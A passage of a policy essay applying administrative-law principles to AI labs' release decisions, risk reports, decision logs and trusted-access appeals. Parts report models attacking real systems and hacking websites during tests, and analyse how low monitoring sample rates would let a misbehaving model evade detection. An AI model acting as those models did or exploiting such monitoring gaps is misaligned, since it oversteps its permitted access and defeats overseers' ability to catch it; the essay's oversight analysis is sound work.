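English law is less strict about requiring reasons. In *Doody* (1993) the House of Lords accepted that public bodies have no general common-law duty to explain their decisions, but it required the Home Secretary to give reasons to the life prisoners in that case. Many statutes also require reasons. Since 2015, English courts have usually had to refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the error. The *Chenery* managers might have lost at once under that rule. The rule avoids the need for a second decision, but it requires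 the court to predict what the decision-maker would have done. An outsider would find this hard to predict for a lab's release decision, so the American practice of sending the decision back seems the better model.

### Predictions at the frontiers of science

Courts are especially reluctant to second-guess scientific forecasts. In 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told the boards that license nuclear plants to assume that long-lived waste, once sealed in a permanent repository, would release nothing into the environment. It acknowledged that this was uncertain because, for example, water might get into the repository and carry radioactive material out. An environmental group and New York State objected that the licensing boards could not take the uncertainty into account. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption without dissent in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources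 Defense Council* (1983). It held that when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise at the frontiers of science, a court "must generally be at its most deferential".

A lab's lawyers would want to quote that sentence, since hardly anyone can predict what a new model will do once millions of people have it. But the Supreme Court had other reasons for upholding the assumption. The Commission had made it for a limited purpose, as one figure in a table of environmental effects used in licensing, while separate programmes studied how to dispose of the waste. It had offset this optimistic figure with a pessimistic one, assuming that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before the repository was sealed. It had also publicly set out the main uncertainties. Two commissioners published their misgivings, and one wrote that the Commission should confront directly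 whether to license any reactors at all given the waste problem.

A lab's forecast that its new model is safe enough to release meets few of these conditions. The forecast often settles the whole question of whether to release the model, whereas the Commission's assumption was one line in a table. Some labs lean towards caution, as OpenAI did in classing GPT-5.3-Codex as High. Labs also publish some of their doubts, but they choose which ones.

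Courts defer to an agency partly because it has expertise and partly because Congress gave it the job. The Supreme Court stressed that the large policy questions about nuclear power belonged to Congress, the agencies it had empowered, the states and ultimately the public. Labs certainly have expertise, but nobody has given them a comparable mandate. They also sell the models they assess, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission didn't sell reactors. In this respect labs are closer to its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the regulatory work to a separate commission.

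This does not mean that a reviewer should ignore a lab's forecasts. The lab has run the tests, and a reviewer who replaced its estimate with their own would usually do worse. A sensible compromise would be to vary the deference with the direction of the possible error. If a lab holds back a profitable model because it can't rule out a serious danger, it bears much of the cost of being wrong, and a reviewer can accept a fairly thin explanation. If it releases the model on an optimistic forecast, other people bear much of the cost, so the reviewer should ask to see the uncertainties, the pessimistic assumptions that offset them and any internal dissent. (This isn't a perfect guide to motive, because a lab may also gain from the publicity of having a model too dangerous to sell.)

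Decisions about how to ration access to a model deserve no scientific deference on most points. Which bank should get the model first, for example, is mostly not a technical question, unlike whether the model can break into a bank's systems.

The deference in *Baltimore Gas* also had a drawback. More than forty years later, nobody has been able to test the assumption that a sealed permanent repository would leak nothing, because the United States still has none for the spent fuel from its commercial reactors.

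### When the decision is to do nothing

Many complaints about labs concern inaction, such as leaving a model online after new evidence of danger or deciding not to repeat an old test. Administrative law helps least with these complaints. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death in Texas and Oklahoma asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against the use of certain drugs for lethal injections, because the agency had never approved them for that purpose. The FDA refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts could not review the refusal.

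Courts presume that they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, for several reasons. An agency can't pursue every violation, and it knows better than a court which cases are worth its staff and money. When it refuses to act, it usually isn't using its power to coerce anyone. A refusal also gives a court less to examine than an action does. This presumption can defeat outsiders' challenges even when they concern nuclear safety. A Justice Department brief describes a case in which people asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to take enforcement action. The Commission declined, and the appeals court dismissed their challenge because neither the statute nor the Commission's regulations contained adequate standards for judging the refusal.

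The presumption does not hold if Congress has set guidelines for enforcement. The Supreme Court contrasted the drug law, which merely authorised the FDA to investigate, with a labour law under which the Secretary of Labor "shall" sue if an inquiry into a union election finds probable cause of a violation. Justice William Brennan added that the ruling did not settle other cases, such as an agency repeatedly refusing to enforce clear statutory language or taking a bribe not to act. Justice Thurgood Marshall would have dropped the presumption. He thought courts should review refusals as they review other decisions, and defer to an agency that was honestly choosing how to spend limited resources.

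The wording of a safety framework matters for the same reason. Anthropic says it may pause whenever it sees fit, which leaves a critic with no standard to hold it to, much as the drug law left the prisoners with none. OpenAI requires a model at the High level to have sufficient safeguards before deployment. That is closer to the labour law, because a critic can at least ask whether the safeguards were sufficient.

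American law offers one good way round the presumption that courts won't review an agency's decision not to enforce. Anyone with an interest can petition an agency to make, change or repeal a rule, and if the agency refuses, it must briefly explain why. In 1999 a group of private organisations petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and in 2003 it refused. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that courts can review such refusals because they are less frequent than decisions not to enforce, more often depend on legal questions, and come with a public explanation. The Court said this review would be "extremely limited", but the EPA still lost by five votes to four.

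The EPA lost Massachusetts v. EPA because its reasons for not regulating greenhouse gases from new cars did not address the test set by the law. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to regulate a pollutant from new cars if, in its judgment, the pollutant contributes to air pollution that may reasonably be expected to endanger the public. The EPA had argued that voluntary programmes were already dealing with the problem, that regulation might weaken the President's hand in climate negotiations, and that regulating car emissions would be an inefficient, piecemeal approach. The Supreme Court said it lacked the expertise to judge these arguments, but held that they had nothing to do with whether greenhouse gases were dangerous. The EPA also could not rely on some remaining uncertainty. If it knew too little to make a reasoned judgment, it had to say so.

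The case also bears on who may sue over a danger that everyone shares. The majority held that Massachusetts had standing because rising seas threatened coastal land it owned, even though others would suffer the same kind of injury. Chief Justice John Roberts, in dissent, dismissed the predicted loss of land as conjecture. He noted that the state's computer model of the coast had an average error of about 30 centimetres, while a witness predicted that the sea would rise 20 to 70 centimetres by 2100. He thought complaints about harm to humanity at large belonged with Congress and the President. Critics of a risky model release face a similar objection, and they might also answer it by finding a petitioner who stands to suffer a specific loss.

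As in the car case, the remedy was modest. The D.C. Circuit's *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007) cancelled the EPA's refusal and sent the petition back to the agency. In 2009, ten years after the petition, the EPA found that greenhouse gases endangered the public.

### A petition to reconsider a release

No lab has to answer such a petition, but a lab could promise to. To see what the petition would need, suppose a lab has released a model that it classes as High for cybersecurity, and it monitors each account for signs of an attack. Months later, a network of hospitals learns that criminals can divide one attack among dozens of accounts so that no single account looks suspicious.

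The petition should first identify the decision by model, version and date, and make clear whether the hospitals object to the original release or to the lab's leaving the model online now. The hospitals might also describe their stake in a sentence or two. If they run old equipment that they can't patch quickly, their position is something like that of Massachusetts with its coastline.

Then the hospitals have to connect the danger to one of the lab's commitments, because the lab has already accepted some danger. They should cite the part of the framework that requires sufficient safeguards, along with the lab's explanation in the system card of why account monitoring was sufficient. Their complaint is that the explanation doesn't address an important aspect of the problem, an attack spread over many accounts.

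The hospitals should date their evidence. If the lab's own testers had warned of divided attacks before the release, the original decision was badly reasoned. If criminals invented the method afterwards, the lab did nothing wrong at the time, but it now has a reason to reconsider. A petition that doesn't distinguish these cases encourages the lab to defend its past conduct, when the hospitals mainly want it to change something. The hospitals should also send the technical details privately, since other criminals would learn the method from a public petition that explained it.

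The hospitals would help their case by proposing something narrower than withdrawing the model, such as keeping ordinary use open to everyone but limiting long unsupervised tasks to verified accounts. If the lab refused without discussing that option, it would repeat the car agency's mistake with airbags. The petition should also state what the hospitals want and by when, perhaps a new test of the monitoring against divided attacks and a written answer within thirty days.

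The lab could grant the request, refuse it with reasons, or say that it doesn't yet know and explain why and what would settle the matter. It should not be able to answer that rivals' models are just as dangerous or that its engineers are busy, unless its framework makes those considerations relevant. Challengers have obligations too. In the nuclear waste case, the Supreme Court repeated that people who take part in an agency's proceedings must make their contentions clear enough to alert the agency to the problem.

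A lab would reasonably worry about volume, especially now that AI can write a plausible petition in seconds. It could answer only petitions that cite a commitment and offer some evidence, and answer duplicates together. A more serious weakness is that the hospitals could not go to court if the lab gave a poor answer. They would at least have a dated refusal with reasons. A regulator, the lab's own board, or an outside reviewer with access to confidential evidence, such as the evaluation organisation METR, could examine that refusal.

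### Does review make agencies slow?

Justice Hugo Black, dissenting in the first *Chenery* case, warned that demands for detailed findings could bog agencies down in "a quagmire of minutiae". The Supreme Court was making the SEC rewrite an order that Black thought perfectly clear. Legal scholars later called the problem ossification. Thomas McGarity's *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992) makes the best-known argument that it occurs. An agency that can't predict which gap in its reasoning a court will object to tries to close all of them. It commissions more studies and answers every comment at length, so each rule takes longer, and officials become reluctant to reopen old rules or start new ones. They may turn to informal guidance, which is quicker to issue and harder to challenge.

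*The Struggle for Auto Safety* (Mashaw and Harfst, 1990) argues that defeats in court helped push the US car safety agency away from making rules and towards recalling defective cars, which was easier to defend but did less for safety. The passive restraint standard went through about 60 rulemaking notices between 1967 and 1981, though the history in *State Farm* suggests that judges were not the main cause of that delay. Congress banned one version of the rule after drivers objected to cars that wouldn't start until they buckled up, and successive secretaries of transportation suspended the requirement, restored it and cancelled it again.

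Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee looked for ossification in two studies. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) analysed federal rulemaking from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural requirements did not seem to stop agencies from acting or, in most cases, from acting in good time. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) examined the Interior Department's rules from 1950 to 1990, a period that includes the years when courts began to review agencies' reasoning more closely, and found only mixed and fairly weak evidence that ossification was a serious problem.

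These results count against the strong claim that review paralyses agencies. They are less reassuring about the most important rules, because most rules in any large sample are routine and a study of published rules can't count those that review deterred agencies from proposing. Richard Pierce made a similar objection in the reply *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012), arguing that the Interior Department was a poor place to look for ossification. Pierce nonetheless thinks the benefits of the duty to give reasons outweigh its drawbacks, and in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) urges the justices to keep applying a strong version of that duty.

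A lab's release decisions are more like the contested rules than the routine ones, but the lab has much less time. The *Chenery* dispute lasted from 1941 to 1947, and the greenhouse gas petition took eight years to reach a final ruling. In that time, a lab would have replaced the model several times. Labs could adopt the duty to give reasons without the long timetable if a reviewer used only existing documents and had to decide within weeks.

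Avoidance would be harder to prevent at a lab than at an agency. An agency that fears review can switch to informal guidance, but the statute it enforces stays the same. A lab could respond to a few embarrassing reviews by making its own framework vaguer, leaving later petitioners with no commitment to cite.

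## Published reasons and decision logs

The hospitals in the invented petition could cite the lab's commitments only because the lab had published them. Besides its system cards and risk reports, Anthropic publishes standalone reports on how its models behave. One of these, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), described Claude models exploiting a basic software flaw and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly because the details could expose weaknesses in their systems.

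### What a risk report must contain

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires each risk report to describe the threats the company assessed, the evidence about each model and the safeguards in place. The report must also assess the remaining risk and discuss whether any model has crossed a capability threshold.

The company must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and if so why. In Anthropic's February 2026 report, this determination and the review of past decisions both start on page 91, so the determination takes up at most a page. An earlier section covers the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company, and the August report has a section on the same subject. This is a case for the company as a whole, but someone who objects to a particular release needs a narrower answer, such as what the world would lose if the model came out two months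 later or went only to verified users.

When Anthropic reviews its past decisions, it must report any notable departures from the safeguards described in its previous report and any safety goals it missed. It must also discuss whether its decisions to deploy models internally between reports still appear reasonable given what it has learned since. This is the closest thing in the policy to a reconsideration, but the company does it on its own schedule and outsiders cannot request it.

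Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists, but it only aims to give a brief justification, which it warns will often be very general. It lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as possible grounds but does not rule out others, so readers may not be able to tell why something was removed. If Anthropic labelled every redaction with its ground, critics could accept the ones that protect the public and dispute the commercial ones.

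The policy does not require the company to publish its staff's objections, which go to the board and the Trust. It also does not require the company to explain why it gives one organisation access to a restricted model and refuses another.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI relies mainly on system cards. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, it promised to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each risk category and its reasoning for the deployment decision. In the card for GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI treated the model as High for biology and cybersecurity but not for AI self-improvement, so a critic can dispute one classification without disputing the others. The framework lets OpenAI redact or summarise its results. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI does not promise to mark each redaction, and the framework sets no regular schedule for revisiting earlier decisions.

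Google DeepMind has been slower to publish. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published the model card weeks later, when outsiders could object only to keeping the model online. In its technical report on Gemini 2.5, however, Google warned that the model had passed an alert threshold for cybersecurity, though not the critical level, and that a revision within months might reach that level. A warning like that lets outsiders object before the next decision. With Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, Google published a separate report assessing the model against the company's Frontier Safety Framework.

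### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's second risk report, published on August 14, 2026, is 186 pages long and covers the company's models as of July 15. Most coverage led with the company's higher estimate of the risk from misaligned models, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) focused on a more serious admission.

Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that block a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. For about eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people, and many vendors could not have screened out even attackers with basic training. The setting that switched off the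 blocking also switched off the logging, so nobody saw what the classifiers would have caught.

Anthropic later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had typed, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of them, and another 378 came from tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks the gap very probably did not raise the real-world risk. It also concluded that similar problems it doesn't know about are more likely to exist.

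The gap was still open when Anthropic published its first risk report in February. The company had rated this risk very low without considering the contractor platforms, and it corrected the rating to low in August. No outsider could have found the mistake by reading the February report, because it left out the platforms where the problem was. The duty to look back did lead to a public correction with dates and numbers. But the policy attaches no consequence to a change from very low to low, so anyone who thought the gap called for more than a correction had no rule to cite.

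In the August report, Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment from very low to low after models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests, although it thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low". Senior staff had argued for and against the change. The public learned of this disagreement in an odd way, through a review by one of the company's own models. Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents, had it review the draft report, and published the review, which took 24 minutes. The review also criticized Anthropic for fully redacting one of the incidents most informative about alignment when it could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

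Some redactions make an argument impossible to assess. A security blogger's analysis, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic lists ten controls that protect its model weights and redacts caveats on six of them without saying which. A reader has to discount all ten or none. Anthropic's reason for withholding the specific weaknesses of its monitoring is easier to accept. It wanted to keep them out of search indexes and future models' training data.

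### What readers could test

Anthropic sets out its case on misalignment as numbered claims, so critics can challenge specific ones. It treats the risk from each type of misalignment as the chance that it occurs, multiplied by the expected harm if it does, multiplied by the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, finds that most of these factors have a verbal rating such as "low", but one, the expected harm if severe, pervasive misalignment went unnoticed, has no rating. The post also identifies the most important claim, which is that the models are unlikely to be able to evade oversight in secret. If that claim is wrong, it is not very reassuring that Anthropic has seen no such misconduct.

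Anthropic argues that a misbehaving model would probably try more than once, and that its monitoring would probably catch at least one attempt. Outsiders can check this argument because the company published the rates at which it samples different kinds of traffic. The argument is quite good for some coding tools, which Anthropic samples at 25%. If the company samples each attempt independently and the monitor recognises every attempt it sees, the chance of catching at least one of ten attempts there is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. The argument is poor for the traffic sampled at 0.2%, where, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, all the cybersecurity incidents that led to the higher rating happened. Under the same assumptions, the chance of catching at least one of ten attempts there is only about 2%, and it would take nearly 350 attempts to make detection more likely than not.

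The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, made a similar objection based on the company's record. By his account, models in an Anthropic test had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a review. That raises the question of whether it would notice next time. He also found many of the claims hard to evaluate from outside. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, which drew on a private version of the report, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

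Readers can also compare versions of a rule. In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" a dangerous group to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. As The Next Web reported, the company concedes in the August report that its models may give significant uplift to such groups, but finds that they don't meet the new threshold. A critic can fairly ask whether they would have met the old one. Mowshowitz no longer takes such thresholds literally. If a model crosses one in a way that seems harmless, he expects the lab to change the threshold or find another way around it.

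### The Midas Project's complaint

The Midas Project based its February 2026 complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex almost entirely on what OpenAI had published. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities, and OpenAI had classed GPT-5.3-Codex as High risk. The Midas Project found no sign that the company had put those safeguards in place before release. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

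OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but pointed to the system card, where it had explained that the safeguards were necessary only if high cybersecurity risk coincided with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked that ability, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests, which its Safety Advisory Group had helped interpret.

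The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for autonomous work, and that the company should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and found no ambiguity.

OpenAI may have been right about what it had meant, but it published its interpretation in the document that accompanied the release, so readers could not tell whether the company had always read the rule this way or had settled on that reading when the model was ready. A dated note from a month earlier would have removed most of the suspicion.

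Nolan reported that the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The complaint has led to no known ruling, but it did draw a public answer and an admission that the rule was unclear, which is more than most outsiders get. No independent party decided which reading of the rule was correct.

Legislators can press harder, as members of Congress did when they used Anthropic's own account of its cybersecurity incidents against it in a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office. The earliest incident had gone undetected for roughly three months, and Anthropic had begun checking its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The members concluded that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

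### Evidence as well as verdicts

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR argues that outsiders need evidence from the labs more than they need auditors to confirm the labs' conclusions. Cotra says that companies' claims about the risk of people losing control of AI are too general to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. An auditor would therefore have little to check. Cotra thinks labs and outside investigators should publish as much as they can of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that readers can form their own views.

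Cotra gives three benefits of openness. Competitors could copy safety methods that work, which is hard now because sharing details privately is socially and legally awkward. Scientists outside the companies, who stand to gain much less than company staff from going faster, could help set standards. Readers could also judge whether an evaluator is careful, incompetent or too friendly with the lab, which they can't tell from a verdict alone. Cotra accepts that complete openness is impossible. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident included an appendix on its methods, but not the prompts or the code.

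One objection to publishing evidence is that it can help people do harm. This risk is most serious in biology, where a detailed account of what a model got right could serve as instructions. It is smaller for evidence about loss of control. A description of how a model misbehaved in a test is seldom much use to a criminal, although a list of the gaps in a lab's monitoring might be. Publication can also help rival labs. Cotra counts this as a benefit when they learn how to monitor models, but publishing training methods could speed up the whole field. Both objections are reasons to withhold particular details, but they don't justify publishing only a one-word rating.

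A harder objection is that publishing gives labs a reason to write guardedly. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed the eleven-month gap and got a headline about bioweapon filters, while, as The Next Web observed, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A cautious lawyer at another lab might conclude that it is better not to look for such gaps, or to describe them too blandly to be quoted. Labs could also conclude from the Midas Project's complaint that a vague framework is easier to defend than a precise one. Candour does have some rewards. Mowshowitz came away from the August report moderately reassured, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all. But one commentator's respect is a weak incentive, and critics who want candour would do well to ask the same questions of labs that have not made such disclosures.

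### The European Union's database of reasons

Online platforms provide a very large-scale test of a legal duty to give reasons. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, a company that removes or demotes a user's post, or suspends an account, must generally send the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must cover the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the law or rule applied, and the ways to seek redress, precisely enough for the user to seek that redress effectively. All but the smaller platforms must also send their statements, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023.

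The eight largest social media platforms in the EU submitted 353 million records in the first 100 days, or about 40 a second. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci analysed all of them in *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2023) and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. They found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent, and that X, formerly Twitter, was the worst case. They put part of the blame on the database's structure, which was poorly suited to some of the platforms' decisions.

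*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023), by Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs, covers 156 million statements from two months. TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X, and X reported using no automation. One of the most common reasons was that content fell outside the scope of the platform's service, from which a reader learns hardly anything. Rishabh Kaushal and colleagues examined another 131 million statements in *Automated Transparency* (2024). They found some gains in transparency, but thought the database left platforms too much discretion over how they reported.

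Researchers could find these oddities because every platform had to fill in the same form. But they usually couldn't check whether a given reason was a good one, because the database doesn't include the posts. Cotra fears that AI safety reporting will likewise give verdicts without the evidence. A user who receives an individual statement can judge the reason better, since they know what they posted.

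Labs could use both methods. A lab may turn away thousands of applicants for a restricted model, so it could send each a short statement of reasons and publish the totals by reason. The lab makes far fewer decisions about whole models, so a person can write up each of those properly.

### A usable decision log

A decision log is a dated public record of decisions, with the reasons and evidence for each and any dissent from it. Challengers would find in one place what they now have to piece together from frameworks, system cards and press reports. The entry below is invented, as are the lab and its model, Heron 2.

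| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release Heron 2 to the public. Only verified accounts may run long unsupervised tasks. |
| Date | March 3, 2027 |
| Decider | Chief executive, on the safety committee's recommendation (five votes to two) |
| Threshold | High for cybersecurity. We read "sufficient safeguards" as catching at least 95% of simulated attacks. |
| Evidence | System card, section 4: monitoring caught 97% of 400 simulated attacks, each from one account. We withhold one annex because it describes ways round the monitoring. |
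| Dissent | Two members wanted to test attacks divided among several accounts first. The chief executive thought the limit on unsupervised tasks was enough protection until then. |
| Conditions | We will test divided attacks by April 15. If we catch fewer than 95%, we will suspend public access. |
| Expiry | June 3, 2027, unless we renew the decision with fresh reasons |
| How to object | Anyone may write to the address on this page, and send sensitive details through the secure form. Someone who took no part in the decision will reply within 30 days. |

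The threshold field records how the lab interpreted its own rule. Such a record would have settled much of the argument between OpenAI and The Midas Project. The field would work best if the lab filled it in before it had the test results. The dissent field gives the number of dissenters and their argument, and must include the answer they received. It leaves out names because staff who expect to see their names in the press may stop objecting. If the hospitals from the earlier example read this entry, they would learn that two insiders had shared their worry about divided attacks, and could send their evidence to the people running the April test.

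If a decision to release a model has an expiry date, the lab must justify the release again every few months, and critics can prepare for a known date. Otherwise, the release stands until somebody proves it was a mistake, usually with evidence only the lab has. Too short a period would turn renewal into a formality, so a lab might reasonably allow longer for a weak model than for one close to a capability threshold.

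The log should include decisions to do nothing, such as declining to repeat an old test, because outsiders would otherwise never learn that anyone had considered acting. It should also include changes to the framework. When the lab finds a mistake, it should add a correction and leave the original entry in place so readers can see what the lab believed at the time. If the lab can't safely publish an entry right away, it could post the date and type of decision, with a deadline for publishing the rest.

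Staff could still fill every field in a decision log with empty phrases such as "outside the scope of the service". But a log of decisions about whole models might have only a few dozen entries a year, so a journalist or a rival lab's safety team could read all of them.

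## Appeals by people refused access

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing itself, but by late 2026 security professionals could also apply to both Anthropic and OpenAI for access. Both companies run trusted access programmes, which give vetted users capabilities that are blocked for everyone else. Refused applicants can prove much of what they say about their own work, so an appeal should suit them better than it suits critics of a model's release.

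### Two trusted access programmes

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. Individuals and organisations can apply for Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malware and checking whether a suspected flaw is real. Red Team Access lets organisations write exploits and attack systems, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses. Specialized Access extends this to critical systems such as power grids and the networks banks use to pay each other. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

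Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed the Red Team reviews. It sets no target for Specialized Access. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic may "review, narrow, or withdraw" anyone's access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme is now called Daybreak. It has had two tiers since August, according to *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (Moon, 2026). With Daybreak Blue, which individuals can join, some of OpenAI's general models refuse fewer defensive requests. Daybreak Red adds specialised cybersecurity models and is open only to organisations. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen the wider "cybersecurity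 ecosystem", as well as the risks.

OpenAI has slightly relaxed its rules for people refused access. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on the company's forum, a security researcher described passing the identity check and then being told that their identity couldn't be verified or their account was ineligible. Support staff replied that the programme "does not support retries or appeals" and that they could neither override the result nor explain it. OpenAI now allows another attempt if the verification process offers one, but Support still can't override a decision or describe the checks behind it, and OpenAI's instructions don't mention appeals.

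The researcher couldn't tell whether OpenAI had refused them or its software had failed. They already belonged to Anthropic's programme, and a teammate had got through OpenAI's process after several tries on different devices. Another user, in *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, had lost access in July 2026 only because their paid plan no longer qualified. They bought a new plan and applied again, but the page kept showing a message to retry. OpenAI had told them by email to contact Support about errors, but Support said the matter was outside its control. Two complaints don't show how common this is, but they suggest that OpenAI should at least tell people whether they have received a decision.

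### Applying again is not an appeal

In an appeal, someone other than the original decision-maker reviews whether the refusal was right. If the applicant applies again instead, the lab makes a new decision and doesn't have to review whether the first one was a mistake.

A new application is better than an appeal when the first application was incomplete. Anthropic warns that a screenshot usually isn't enough to prove a qualification. A firm that sent one can reapply a week later with a link to the public register. An appeal would probably take longer, and the reviewer would have to conclude that the refusal was correct on the evidence the firm had sent.

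But suppose the firm sent everything on Anthropic's list and a reviewer misread the date on its business registration. Anthropic says it will email a decision or a request for more information, but it doesn't promise to give reasons for a refusal. The firm might spend its week collecting better client references, which were never the problem. Even if the next reviewer reads the date correctly, nobody learns that the first one got it wrong, and other firms may suffer from the same mistake. (Applicants can download a copy of what they submitted, so an appeal would at least have a file to work from.)

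OpenAI also relied on new applications when the mistake was its own. After correcting a technical issue in its verification process, it removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and apologised. It emailed the users that they could reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. Some of them may never have qualified, but an appeal could have determined who had met the rules in force when OpenAI let them in, and restored those users' access.

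### Accountability for reasonableness

Health insurers were refusing people things they need long before AI labs were. In *Limits to Health Care* (1997), the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin asked what would entitle a private insurer to make such decisions. They called their answer accountability for reasonableness and developed it in *Setting Limits Fairly* (2002).

Their starting point was that fair-minded people disagree about how to ration care. Some would treat the sickest patients first even if the treatment helps them only a little, while others would treat whoever stands to benefit most. Since no principle that everyone accepts settles the matter, Daniels and Sabin looked for a procedure that people could accept even when they would have decided differently. It has four conditions:

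- Publicity: the insurer makes its decisions and the reasons for them accessible to the public.
- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting varied needs with limited resources.
- Revision and appeals: people can challenge a decision, and the insurer can revise it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- Enforcement: voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the insurer meets the other three conditions.

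The framework doesn't fit a trusted access programme perfectly. An insurer usually refuses a treatment because the money could do more good elsewhere, whereas a lab refuses mainly because the applicant might be an attacker, or careless enough to help one. An insurer's members have also paid into a common fund, which gives them a claim that a stranger applying to a lab doesn't have. Still, a hospital's patients can suffer if its security team can't get a tool that attackers have, so both kinds of refusal raise much the same question about what entitles a private company to refuse.

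Anthropic does fairly well on publicity, since it publishes the evidence it wants from each kind of applicant. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation, for example, needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two certified testers, and a recent client reference, report or statement of work. Anyone can check a firm against that list, although Anthropic warns that meeting it doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI's factors are much harder to apply, since almost any security team could claim to strengthen the ecosystem. Daniels and Sabin wanted the reasons for decisions to be public as well as the criteria, but neither lab's help pages give the number of refusals or the grounds for them.

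Labs have a security reason not to explain refusals in detail, since the details could show an attacker which forged document to improve. That justifies hiding the signs of fraud a lab looks for, but hardly justifies hiding that a certificate has expired or that the name on it doesn't match the account. A lab could tell applicants which requirement they failed without explaining how it found out.

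Most of the requirements seem relevant. Proof that a client has authorised a test distinguishes a legitimate tester from an attacker, and the physical security key that OpenAI requires of individuals makes it harder for a thief to use an approved account. OpenAI also states that a commercial contract doesn't guarantee access. The reason both labs limit individual applications to paying customers is less clear. Payment details may help to identify someone, but a volunteer who maintains widely used software is no less trustworthy on a free plan. The US government's role in Specialized Access could be contentious too. It may reassure an American power company but leave a foreign one wondering whose interests the review serves.

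Daniels and Sabin's framework has a weakness here. They turned to procedure because fair-minded people disagree about principles, but such people can also disagree about which reasons are relevant. Fair-minded Americans and Brazilians, for example, might well differ over whether an applicant's nationality should count. The framework would require the lab to state its position and hear arguments against it, but wouldn't determine what that position should be.

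Neither programme meets the third condition for individual refusals, because neither names anyone independent of the first decision to review it. Both companies have revised their general rules. Anthropic replaced a single level of access with three, and OpenAI relaxed its ban on retries. Complaints may have contributed to those changes, but applicants have no assured way to get a rule changed.

The labs do worst on enforcement. OpenAI's terms for participating organisations allow it to take any action it considers necessary "in its sole discretion" to protect its services or its business, including ending access without a refund. Anthropic's wording is narrower because it ties withdrawal to policy violations, though Anthropic decides whether a violation has occurred. A lab needs to be able to cut off a suspected attacker at once, but that doesn't mean it should also make the final decision,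 a month later, on whether its suspicion was correct.

### Appeals against online platforms

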